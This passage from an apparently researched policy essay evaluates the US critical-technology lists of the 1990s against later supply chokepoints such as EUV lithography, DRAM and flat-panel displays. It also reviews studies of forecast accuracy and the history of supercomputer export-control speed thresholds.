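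| Living systems | Medical technology; biotechnology; farming and food; human systems |
| Manufacturing | Making separate products; processing materials in a continuous flow; fabrication and machining at very small scales |
| Materials | Materials; structures |
| Transportation | Propulsion and power; aerodynamics; human interface; avionics and controls; systems integration |

The White House stayed within Congress's limit of 30 by choosing broad headings, such as "materials" and "communications", each of which counted as one area. The 1989 law did not limit how broad an entry could be, so the cap did not force choices between technologies. The full list in another appendix named more specific technologies under these headings, but the limit did not apply to them.

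None of the eight criteria concerns the number of suppliers, the availability of substitutes or the time a buyer would need to replace a lost source. The closest is the criterion about research that private companies will not fund. It describes an externality, one of the three factors in Ding and Dafoe's formula, but it addresses too little research rather than the risk that a supplier might stop selling. Many chokepoints would do poorly on the criterion about discovery, because refining methods and other mature processes change slowly. A metal would have earned no credit for being produced almost entirely in one foreign country.

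The next stage of the work could not correct this. The White House compared the technical performance of the United States and other countries in each area, deliberately leaving out market success, government policy and corporate spending. It concentrated on Japan and Europe and considered other countries only when they were at or near the leading edge, so a country that dominated the supply of a low-technology product would not have appeared. It also rated Europe as a single unit, by the best capability in any one country, so a technology that one European company controlled would have looked the same as one that a dozen companies shared.

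The comparison found the United States ahead or level in all 27 areas, although its lead was shrinking in many. The White House cautioned that a lead in developing technology does not guarantee a leading market share. A technological lead also does not protect a country against a cutoff, because the country can do the best research in a field and still buy a necessary input from a rival.

### What critics said about the lists

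Critics had pointed out most of these weaknesses before 1995. The National Academy of Engineering found in 1991 that most of the reports had little or no original research or theory behind them. The compilers defined their criteria loosely and said little about how they had applied them. Some had to judge whether a technology could bring "revolutionary" improvements. The Academy noted that companies that stake their fortunes on such predictions are often wrong, and it saw no reason to trust the committees more.

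The lists agreed closely with one another. Five of the reports named high-performance computing, advanced semiconductors, dense data storage and optoelectronics, which combines light and electronics. Nine of the ten technologies on the aerospace industry's list were also on the Pentagon's. The reviewers saw strength in this consensus but also suspected that it might reflect fashion. The agreement is weaker evidence because the compilers did not work independently. The 1991 panel reviewed the earlier lists before it finished its own, and the candidates for the 1995 list came from Defense Department documents. That source partly explains why John Gibbons, the president's science adviser, could point out that future military systems would need superior technology in 21 of the 27 areas.

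The reviewers' most damaging criticism was that some entries were so broad that trying to lead in all of them would mean trying to lead in everything. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (1992) surveyed 121 defence contractors, and 92 of them reported spending $2.9 billion in 1990 on goals in the Pentagon's plan. That was almost half of what they spent under a programme that lets contractors charge their own research and bidding costs to the government. The Pentagon itself planned to spend about 52 percent of its 1992 technology budget, excluding missile defence, on the 21 technologies. If later chokepoints were spread across technologies in the same way as that money, a list this broad would include about half of them by chance.

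The compilers also disagreed about what "critical" meant. The Pentagon considered a technology critical if it kept American weapons superior, while Commerce defined an emerging technology as one that created products and raised productivity. The White House based its definition on the importance of the larger system a technology belonged to. By that definition, every part of an important fighter aircraft is critical, including parts that any machine shop could make. Bimber and Popper (1994), two researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, set out to examine the concept and offer a more meaningful interpretation of it in *What is a Critical Technology?*

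Defence analysts already had terms that came closer to describing a chokepoint. A 1987 National Defense University study, which GAO quoted in 1992, defined a foreign source as any supplier outside the United States and Canada. A foreign dependency was a source for which neither country had an immediately available alternative. A foreign vulnerability was a source whose loss would endanger national security by preventing production of a critical weapon system or making the system much less capable. These definitions ignore the number of foreign suppliers, so an item that five friendly countries sell could still count as a dependency. But they cover substitutes and the consequences of a cutoff, and the White House's 1995 criteria included neither.

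For the fourth report in the series, OSTP asked RAND to interview business leaders instead of updating the list. *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998) describes long conversations at 39 firms, usually with one senior executive at a time and mostly at the company's site. Many executives described technology more as a continuing process involving suppliers, customers and trained people than as a product. Bucy's group had made a similar point in 1976 when it put know-how above finished goods. If the executives were right, a list of named technologies leaves out much of what makes a company capable. Popper and colleagues proposed replacing the list with a continuing exchange among industry, government and universities.

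The interview answers also depended on who was asked and in what role. Executives first named technologies that were critical to their own companies, most often software, microelectronics and telecommunications, and sensors and imaging. When asked to answer as technically literate members of the public, they mentioned energy, the environment and living systems much more. Popper (1998) adds in *Critical Technologies*, a summary of the study, that the executives regarded manufacturing technology as a long-standing weakness that left the country reliant on foreign makers of advanced production equipment. The executives had to buy these machines and were describing a dependence on suppliers. Interviews with buyers may therefore be a better way to find chokepoints than a committee's ranking of fields, although executives can only report the dependencies that their companies know about.

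### The defence that the lists were for budgets

The compilers have a good answer to much of this, which is that they never set out to predict leverage. The White House stated in 1995 that its list was meant to set priorities for federal research, stretch slowly growing budgets, give agencies common priorities and guide industry towards joint projects. The November 1989 law called for a list of technologies the United States needed to develop, so a raw material that it only needed to buy fell outside the assignment. On this view, it is unfair to criticise the list for ignoring suppliers.

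That defence is fair to the people who wrote the lists, but it is less persuasive for the lists themselves because they also did poorly as budget tools. A December 1991 law, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, required the president to use the national list as a starting point, choose critical technologies from it and write a research strategy for each, with five-year budget estimates. These strategies would have turned the list into a plan, but the National Academy of Engineering had found that the early reports contained little about how much new money was needed, where it would come from or what it would buy. In 1995 the White House's *Activities Related to Critical Technologies*, a chapter of the third report, acknowledged that the list covered so many programmes that it was "impossible to describe or even list most of these here".

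The Pentagon tried harder, giving a budget for each of the 21 technologies in its 1991 plan. It projected that their share of technology spending, including missile defence, would rise from about 35 percent in 1992 to about 40 percent in 1997, even as total military research spending fell. This is the best evidence that a list could steer money. But the entries were broad enough to take in many existing projects, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase would have been new effort and how much relabelling. In a second 1992 report, *Defense Industrial Base*, GAO noted that Pentagon officials had been unable to give Congress detailed figures on funding for the critical technologies. It recommended clearer guidance to the military services on how to link their spending to the plan.

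The lists were more useful as arguments for keeping research money. In 1995 a new Congress wanted to cut the administration's joint programmes with industry, and Gibbons called the third report one of the best arguments for federal support he had seen. A broad list suits that purpose because it helps defend every programme on it, but it is little help in deciding which programme to cut.

Few officials seem to have paid the series much attention. Bush sent Congress the second report on 19 January 1993, the day before he left office, with a one-sentence letter. In *Identifying critical technologies in the United States*, Popper and Wagner (2003) examined why the work of 1989 to 1999 had attracted so little interest from decision-makers. In 1998 Congress changed the name of the RAND centre that had supported the reports from the Critical Technologies Institute to the Science and Technology Policy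 Institute. The panel's legal mandate expired at the end of 2000.

The budget defence also does not explain why nobody else in the government was looking at suppliers. A third GAO report titled *Defense Industrial Base* found that the Pentagon kept no systematic data on the smaller firms that supply its main contractors, and generally did not know whether or how far it relied on foreign technology. GAO's *Industrial Base* (1994) noted that analysts had already proposed screening for vulnerability by measuring the number and market shares of suppliers. The experts GAO consulted agreed that the government was not collecting the necessary data, and thought that collecting it for selected critical items would cost little compared with the price of a major weapon.

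## What the lists of the 1990s got right and wrong

Governments drew up the national lists to guide budgets, but each entry also predicted that a technology would matter. Thirty years later, most of those predictions can be judged. The table scores seven of them. This selection favors the lists, because five of the seven come close to something that a state later used as leverage.

| Entry | What happened later | Verdict |
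|---|---|---|
| Preparation of gallium arsenide (Pentagon, 1989) | China restricted raw gallium from 2023 | Miss, but close |
| Machine intelligence and robotics (Pentagon, 1991); artificial intelligence (White House, 1995) | The United States restricted AI chips from 2022 | Too broad to score |
| Parallel processing (White House, 1995) | The same AI chip controls | Too broad to score |
| Micro/nanofabrication (White House, 1995) | The Netherlands withheld an advanced lithography machine from China in 2019 | Too broad to score |
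| DRAM memory chips, under data storage (White House, 1995) | The United States restricted stacked DRAM for AI from December 2024 | Hit, on a generous reading |
| High-definition displays (White House, 1995) | Japan lost its lead, and no state cut off the supply of panels | False alarm |
| High-resolution scanning (White House, 1995) | No state gained leverage from it | False alarm |

The two false alarms, displays and scanning, were also the only weaknesses that the White House's 1995 report singled out in its largest field. The report's chapter *Information and Communication* rated the United States ahead, or at least at parity, in almost every technology except those two. The supplies that later mattered most for AI were in areas where the White House saw little to worry about.

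### Flat-panel displays

In an active-matrix display, every dot on the screen has its own transistor, which makes the picture sharp and fast enough for a laptop. Japanese companies held 95 percent of this market, then worth $2.2 billion, and 90 percent of the market for flat panels of all types. Their advantage was production skill. Since 1991 they had raised the share of panels that came off the line in working order from 5 percent to nearly 80 percent.

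Flat-panel displays appeared to be a chokepoint. Buyers had few suppliers, laptops could not use bulky picture tubes instead, and a new manufacturer would need years to reach good yields. White House analysts noticed because here they looked at market shares, which their method was supposed to exclude.

The White House predicted that American companies would "probably achieve technological parity with Japan by the turn of the century". The forecast depended on their starting large-scale production, either alone or through the National Display Initiative, which the Clinton administration launched in 1994 with a plan to spend nearly $600 million over five years. That production never came, and OIS Optical Imaging Systems, a Michigan company that made panels for military aircraft, closed in 1998. The White House was right that American companies were strong in a narrower field, the machines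 used to make panels. Applied Materials went on to sell deposition equipment to display factories across Asia, and Corning sold them glass.

The South Korean companies Samsung and LG built large display factories in the 1990s and overtook the dominant Japanese companies around the turn of the century. Taiwanese companies followed, and China became the largest producer in the late 2010s. The same White House chapter reported that Samsung, two and a half years behind the Japanese leaders in memory chips in the mid-1980s, had become the first company to make a million 16-megabit chips a month. This suggested that South Korean companies could catch up in displays too, but the display assessment compared only Japan, the United States and Europe.

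Japan's government never used the panels as a weapon. The Pentagon complained that Japanese manufacturers were unwilling to develop special displays for it, but the companies made a commercial choice to favor the much larger laptop market. The American government did interfere with the trade. In 1991 it put an anti-dumping duty of about 63 percent on Japanese active-matrix panels, and computer makers responded by moving laptop assembly abroad. Washington withdrew the duty in 1993.

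The entry is therefore a false alarm, and Korean competition removed the danger, not the American programme. However, Japan did gain leverage over display makers in 2019, when it tightened export licensing for fluorinated polyimide, a film that South Korean companies used in flexible screens. As with gallium, the leverage came from a material further up the supply chain. Chinese companies also now make most of the world's liquid-crystal panels, so a dependence that was harmless when Japan was the supplier may not stay harmless.

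### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines and fit more transistors on a chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

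The White House's 1995 entry on micro/nanofabrication covers EUV, but also every other way of making very small things. A Department of Defense report on manufacturing initiatives was more specific, naming X-ray lithography among the technologies that the department's research agency, DARPA, was developing. Industry eventually dropped the main X-ray method in favor of EUV, which uses a longer wavelength.

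The decision that mattered came from a different part of the government. The November 1989 law behind the White House series also allowed the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories to sign cooperative research agreements with companies. These agreements let a laboratory negotiate patent rights and licences in advance, subject to approval by department headquarters. In 1993 OTA thought the federal laboratories had resources that could help chipmakers, but was unsure whether the laboratories would be able to do so.

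*Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, describes how three Energy Department laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore) developed EUV lithography from the late 1980s with money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme. When budgets shrank, chipmakers feared the work would be lost. In March 1997 a consortium led by Intel, with Motorola and AMD, agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million to continue it.

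The consortium's chipmakers needed equipment companies to turn the research into lithography machines, so the consortium began negotiating licences with several, including Nikon of Japan. Nikon had half the world market for lithography equipment, while American suppliers together had less than 10 percent. Opponents argued that Nikon would take technology that taxpayers had paid for and might destroy the American industry. Supporters replied that the consortium was funding the work and was entitled to the best manufacturers it could find, and that the requirement to manufacture in the United States and existing export controls were enough protection. The law favoured companies that would manufacture in America, but it did not exclude foreign ones.

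Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged the project better designed and managed than earlier agreements of its kind, but said it showed how hard it is to balance political and economic goals. The compromise was to exclude Nikon and admit ASML, a Dutch company. The Energy Department approved ASML's participation in 1999, and ASML promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the consortium's American licensee and the last large American maker of lithography machines. The American lithography industry ended up with a foreign company, as opponents had warned, though it was ASML rather than Nikon.

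EUV then took almost two more decades to become useful. The light comes from a laser hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and for years the source was too weak for a factory. In 2011 staff at Cymer, the Californian company developing the source, joined colleagues from the Berkeley laboratory and the industry consortium SEMATECH in asking for federal research support. *Next Generation Lithography* (Bendik, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) put the EUV source first among its proposed research areas. ASML bought Cymer in 2013. Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV by then, and ASML was the only supplier when chipmakers began volume production with it around 2018 and 2019.

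The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list did better than any priority list here. Before ASML sold its first EUV system, the list already controlled lithography machines by the wavelength of their light, and the limit now covers anything shorter than 193 nanometres. Officials did not have to predict which advanced method would win, because every plausible successor used shorter wavelengths and fell under the same threshold. The entry counts as a hit, although its simple threshold missed some capable machines of the older generation, which governments began to control separately in 2023.

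As a member, the Netherlands had to license any sale. It granted ASML a licence in 2018 to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be the chipmaker SMIC, but let the licence lapse in 2019. Reuters reported in January 2020 that this followed a long American campaign, and that American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules could cover a foreign-made machine if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, but ASML's machine was below that threshold. The American export controls that supporters of the 1997 agreement had relied on did not cover the resulting machine, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale.

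The United States did not necessarily give away a chokepoint in the 1990s, because an American company might not have succeeded with EUV. Nikon failed despite having half the market and its own EUV programme. ASML needed German mirrors and Cymer's light source, and later took money from Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Excluding Nikon may have helped create a single supplier, though nobody can say whether Nikon would have lasted with a licence. Still, a government trying to preserve its future leverage would have learned more from the licensing terms of that one EUV agreement than from all 27 areas on the 1995 list.

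### Memory chips, parallel computing and AI

Fear of losing the memory-chip market to Japan drove much of American technology policy in the late 1980s. DRAM, a computer's working memory, was the chip industry's main high-volume product. Washington helped fund SEMATECH, a consortium of about 80 percent of the leading American chipmakers. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, SEMATECH concentrated on the standard silicon process used for memory and the other products Japanese companies were targeting. Cypress Semiconductor, which made specialised chips, objected that this favoured the established mass-market technology.

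By 1995 the alarm had passed, and the White House found Japanese, Korean, European and American companies roughly equal in DRAM. New factories cost a billion dollars, which was forcing companies into international alliances, and the White House expected these alliances to keep the regions roughly equal. It listed partnerships between Hitachi and Texas Instruments, between IBM, Siemens and Toshiba, between Hitachi and Goldstar, and between Samsung and NEC. Of those eight companies, only Samsung still makes DRAM. Hitachi and NEC merged their memory businesses into Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 and was bought by the American company Micron. Siemens's memory business passed to Qimonda, which became insolvent in 2009. Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, another Korean company, now supply nearly all of the world's DRAM outside China.

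The high cost of factories drove most of the companies out, although the White House had thought it would spread the technology. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that feed data to AI processors. The 1995 report had named DRAM, so the entry counts as a hit under the rules used here. It is a weak hit, because the White House's reasoning implied that many suppliers would remain. If a hit also required the right reason, this entry would be a miss and the table would have no hits.

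Parallel computing is harder to judge, because much of what the White House wrote about it was right. It expected machines with up to thousands of processors working on a problem at once to be the only way to reach a trillion calculations a second in the foreseeable future. It also saw that Japan's excellent hardware would not be enough, because Japan lagged in operating systems and application software. Modern AI runs on parallel processors, and software is still a large part of what ties users to Nvidia, the leading American designer.

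But the White House was thinking of supercomputers for weapons design, climate research and the human genome, and it warned that they might stay in a small niche because they were hard to program. The entry identifies an approach to computing but doesn't say which hardware suppliers to watch. Someone who followed its advice would have watched supercomputer makers, while the chokepoint eventually developed among companies that designed graphics chips for video games and the Taiwanese factories that made them.

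Artificial intelligence is an even broader category. The Pentagon's 1991 plan listed "machine intelligence and robotics". The 1995 chapter covered speech and image recognition, expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), robot control, game playing and neural networks, and noted that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once they understand it. The uses it foresaw, such as searching satellite photographs and guiding weapons, now exist. Its comparison with Japan came from a 1993 study of knowledge-based systems, in which the Japanese were strongest in fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth, for consumer goods, railways and elevators. The chapter was right that AI would matter, but it did not identify computing power as the scarce input and gave no help in predicting where control over AI would lie.

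### American missteps in the rivalry with Japan

Ding and Dafoe examined the same period for a different kind of error. They call an asset a false positive if American officials treated it as strategic but Ding and Dafoe's theory would have excluded it, and a false negative if officials did not treat it as strategic but the theory would have included it. These terms compare officials' decisions with a theory, whereas "false alarm" and "miss" compare them with later cutoffs. The facts Ding and Dafoe collected are useful for both comparisons.

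The "high-tech" label was the lists' broadest false positive. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, and councils and commissions multiplied in response. The figure covered whole industries, so it included everything the office-machine industry made, even scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

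Defining a strategic technology too broadly can make a dependence worse, as the case of machine tools shows. In 1986 the US government declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports to the United States from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard models that no country dominated, and producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were beginning to offer alternatives to Japanese ones. The limits held back those new suppliers too. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials should have focused on narrower products, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan did dominate American imports. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry and removed the long-term danger.

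The best example of a critical supply that no list had identified is a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. In November 1988 its only producer, Avtex, which also made fibres for clothing, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. Qualifying another supplier would have taken longer than the remaining stock would last, so the government and the aerospace industry arranged to keep Avtex open. Rayon is an old technology and would have looked out of place on the lists beside supercomputers and superconductors. The supply had every feature of a chokepoint except a hostile owner, but the case gets no verdict here because no foreign state gained leverage from it.

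They also criticise the Pentagon over software, which it had rightly listed as critical, though the listing had little effect. The Pentagon's weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. It created a standard language, Ada, but the office in charge of spreading it never had a budget above $7 million, and the military services resisted.

Ding and Dafoe credit the government with doing best on dependency, counting sixteen studies of foreign reliance in defence production. According to those studies, Japanese companies supplied most of the gallium arsenide used in certain transistors for missiles and radar. In displays, gallium arsenide and machine tools, officials were right that supply was concentrated in Japan, but Japan was an ally and never exploited its position. The rivalry was commercial, and officials treated Japan's commercial strength as a security threat in their lists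 and studies.

### Forecasting arrival and forecasting control

Research on the accuracy of technology forecasts helps explain why entries on the lists can look impressive and still fail as guides to chokepoints. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 predictions made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, such as that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists, working separately, rated the predictions they felt competent to judge on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements.

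The predictions scored 0.76 on average. Those about information technology, including sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in forecasts from 1967. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. One explanation Albright considered was that computing already followed steady trends that forecasters could extend, such as the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

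Other scoring rules give much lower figures. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that only two of nine attributes, method and time horizon, had a significant effect on accuracy, and that forecasts based on quantitative methods did better. Their colleague Mullins applied the approach to 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000 in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study by the consultancy Bryce (now BryceTech). Her team found 761 forecasts precise enough to assess and could check 435 of them.

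She counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date. By that standard, 35 percent of all the forecasts and 37 percent of the technology forecasts succeeded. Those that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 percent, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

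Much of the gap between 0.76 and 37 percent comes from the scoring rules. If a 1995 prediction said a weapon would exist in 2020 and the weapon appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as true, because they asked only whether the weapon existed by 2020. Mullins would count it as a failure, because her window would run from mid-2012 to mid-2027. Fye and colleagues found the same split between methods, with experts best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when.

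Neither approach settles how good the forecasters were. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, concluded in its essay *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that such exercises teach little, because most old forecasts are vague, state no level of confidence and can't be compared with a simple baseline. Without a baseline, anyone can score well by predicting easy things. This is a serious problem for the critical-technology lists, since someone predicting in 1995 that computers would become more important had almost no risk of being wrong.

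The most important detail for the question of leverage is that Kott and Perconti told their assessors to count a technology as available if any technologically developed country had it, whichever military had access to it. By that standard the 1990s lists would do very well. Their compilers generally knew which technologies were coming, including displays, dense memory, parallel computers and useful AI. One exception was asynchronous transfer mode, a switching method for telephone and data networks that the White House covered at length but that cheaper internet equipment later displaced.

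Predicting who will control a technology is harder. Suppose ten companies are trying to build a new kind of machine, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of succeeding.

- The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.
- The chance that exactly one succeeds, leaving a single supplier, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 27 percent.
- The chance that a particular company, named in advance, is that single supplier is 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 2.7 percent.

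Forecasting only the supplier's country is easier. If four of the ten companies are in one country, the chance that the sole supplier comes from there is about 11 percent. Real companies' fortunes are not independent, and single suppliers often emerge because competitors leave the market or are sold, as Silicon Valley Group was. Those events depend on mergers, subsidies and licensing decisions, which follow no steady trend that a forecaster could extend. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and that experts did little better than anyone else. Control over a technology is one of its effects. Leverage also requires a state willing to use it, so a forecaster in 1995 would have had to foresee Washington's concern about Chinese chip factories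 in 2019.

Missed technologies are another problem for these studies. Kott and Perconti checked only the technologies that forecasters had named, though they consider failing to anticipate a technology as serious as wrongly predicting one. For chokepoints, a miss is arguably worse, because an unlisted dependence gets no stockpile or second supplier.

Counting existing suppliers, as defence analysts had proposed, avoids some of the difficulty, and the Commerce Department did this for chipmaking materials. *Semiconductor Materials 1997* reports that two American companies had stopped trying to challenge foreign domination in ceramic materials, and that research spending in that area had fallen by 94 percent between 1991 and 1995. But a count of suppliers covers only the present, so it can mislead about the future as badly as a forecast. In 1993 such a count would have put Japanese display panels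 near the top of the list.

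## Speed limits on computers and key limits on encryption, 1980s to 2006

By the time the White House named computing a critical field in 1995, the Commerce Department had been licensing individual computers by speed for several years. Those limits are the closest precedent for the thresholds on AI chips, and they were in force long enough for us to see how well such a threshold holds up over time.

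Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer sale to a Communist country needed a licence. By then, factories around the world were making millions of cheap personal computers, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Exports of the fastest machines were easier to control because only American and Japanese companies were serious suppliers. In 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate those exports jointly, and for seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. They never published the terms, and manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995).

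### The measure and its successive limits

The number was a computer's "composite theoretical performance", its peak calculation rate in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers it worked on. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a w-bit operation counted as 1/3 + w/96 of one, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. TPP, the measure for AI chips, includes a similar adjustment.

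The MTOPS rating gave little weight to how fast a machine moved data between its processors and memory, and none to its software. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials, company representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

From January 1996 a country's limit depended on which of four tiers it was in. Buyers in Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there at first faced a lower limit than civilian ones. The table gives the general definition of a supercomputer for 1992 and 1994, and the Tier 3 limits after that.

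| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Approximate months until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1992 (rule) | 195 | 195 | 24 |
| 24 February 1994 (rule) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 23 |
| 25 January 1996 (rule) | 7,000 | 2,000 | 42 |
| July 1999 (announcement) | 12,300 | 6,500 | 7 |
| 1 February 2000 (announcement) | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 |
| 30 August 2000 (announcement) | 28,000 | 28,000 | 5 |
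| 19 January 2001 (rule) | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12 |
| 2 January 2002 (announcement) | 190,000 | 190,000 | 52 |
| 24 April 2006 (rule) | New measure: 0.75 weighted teraflops | Same | |

The figures for 1992 and 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the later ones come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration published the January 2001 rule as *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). That bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which published the rule that ended the use of MTOPS (2006).

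Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about once a year, but ordinary computers kept catching up with it. Soon after his election, Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian workstation maker, where an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations had passed it. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, McLoughlin and Fergusson note, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for any buyer in China.

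Congress made the limits harder to change. In 1997, worried that foreign weapons programmes were getting American machines, it required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. By 2000, the wait was almost as long as the time between increases. Clinton announced an increase on 1 February that took effect on 14 August, and he announced the next one on 30 August.

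### The lowest speed that officials could still control

In 1995 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS, and Commerce and Defense gave Goodman's group about three months to help work out a better one. The group reasoned that a limit serves a purpose only if some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers and some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems. It can be enforced only if the computers have features that make control possible.

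Under these premises, the speed limit had a minimum and a maximum. The minimum was the "lower bound of controllability", the speed of the fastest machine that governments and companies could not realistically keep track of. The maximum was the lowest speed above that minimum that a military use required, because a higher limit would leave machines fast enough for that use uncontrolled.

Computers were harder to track, and so to control, if they were small and cheap, if dealers rather than the manufacturer sold them, if thousands were in use, or if they were old enough to have a second-hand market. Upgrades were a particular problem because a buyer could get a small version of some machines without special controls and add processors later without the maker's help. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge with 2 processors for $128,000 and with 18 for $1.2 million. Goodman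 and colleagues treated a model of this kind as uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale.

Goodman and colleagues estimated that in mid-1995 export controls could no longer restrict computers slower than 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected this floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Most military uses were already below the floor. Goodman and colleagues concluded that nobody could still control the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode. Military uses that still needed faster machines began at about 7,000, with sensor design and radar signal processing, and another group, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense, but only for a year or two, and they recommended a review at least every twelve months.

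The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 and did not change it for three and a half years. It set the military limit at 2,000, well below the floor, and officials could not tell GAO how they had chosen that number.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticized the Stanford study. It found no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's thresholds were vague (the number of units that becomes hard to track could be 200 or several thousand), and the researchers had not estimated what tracking would cost. Nor had they assessed what China or Russia could do with faster machines, although that was part of their assignment. Goodman said the government did not collect the data. The administration had not assessed the threat either.

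GAO then found little foreign availability. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and their few Japanese and European competitors faced controls similar to the American ones. China, India and Russia had built their own machines. China announced one at 13,000 MTOPS, but outside observers rated the three countries' machines at no more than about 2,500.

Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO answered that American law did not make "choke point" a test for exports and cited the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies, which described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare.

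GAO and Commerce addressed different parts of what makes a chokepoint. GAO was right that there were few suppliers and that they mostly cooperated. Commerce's better argument was that a buyer who could not get a supercomputer might be able to substitute smaller machines that no one was tracking.

### Clusters of cheap machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined into one system by a network and coordinating software. In the mid-1990s anyone could download suitable software for free, and the computers and network cards were standard products, none of which exceeded the limit.

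In 1995, Goodman's group still declined to base the floor on clusters, because the networks linking them were typically 10 to 100 times worse than the internal connections of a large machine, in both capacity and delay. This hardly matters for a job that splits into independent pieces, such as analysing thousands of separate images, but it matters a great deal in weather prediction, where each processor works on one patch of the atmosphere and constantly needs results from its neighbours. Early tests found that clusters could not compete with tightly connected machines on such problems.

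Five years later GAO found that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian facility on the American blacklist of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would automate. GAO called the whole control system "ineffective".

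It also found that the president's justifications for raising the limits mentioned clusters but did not tell Congress that clusters had already passed the new limits. The August 2000 report described only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers at speeds up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new measure did not fully meet the 1997 law's requirements either.

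### How long a threshold lasts

A simple calculation explains why the limits aged so quickly. Suppose a government sets a limit at k times the speed of mainstream machines, and mainstream speed doubles every d months. After t months mainstream speed has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). It reaches the limit when that factor equals k, so the limit lasts

t = d × log₂(k)

If mainstream computers double in speed every 18 months, they reach a limit set at 8 times their current speed after three doublings, or 54 months. Each further doubling of the limit adds only 18 months.

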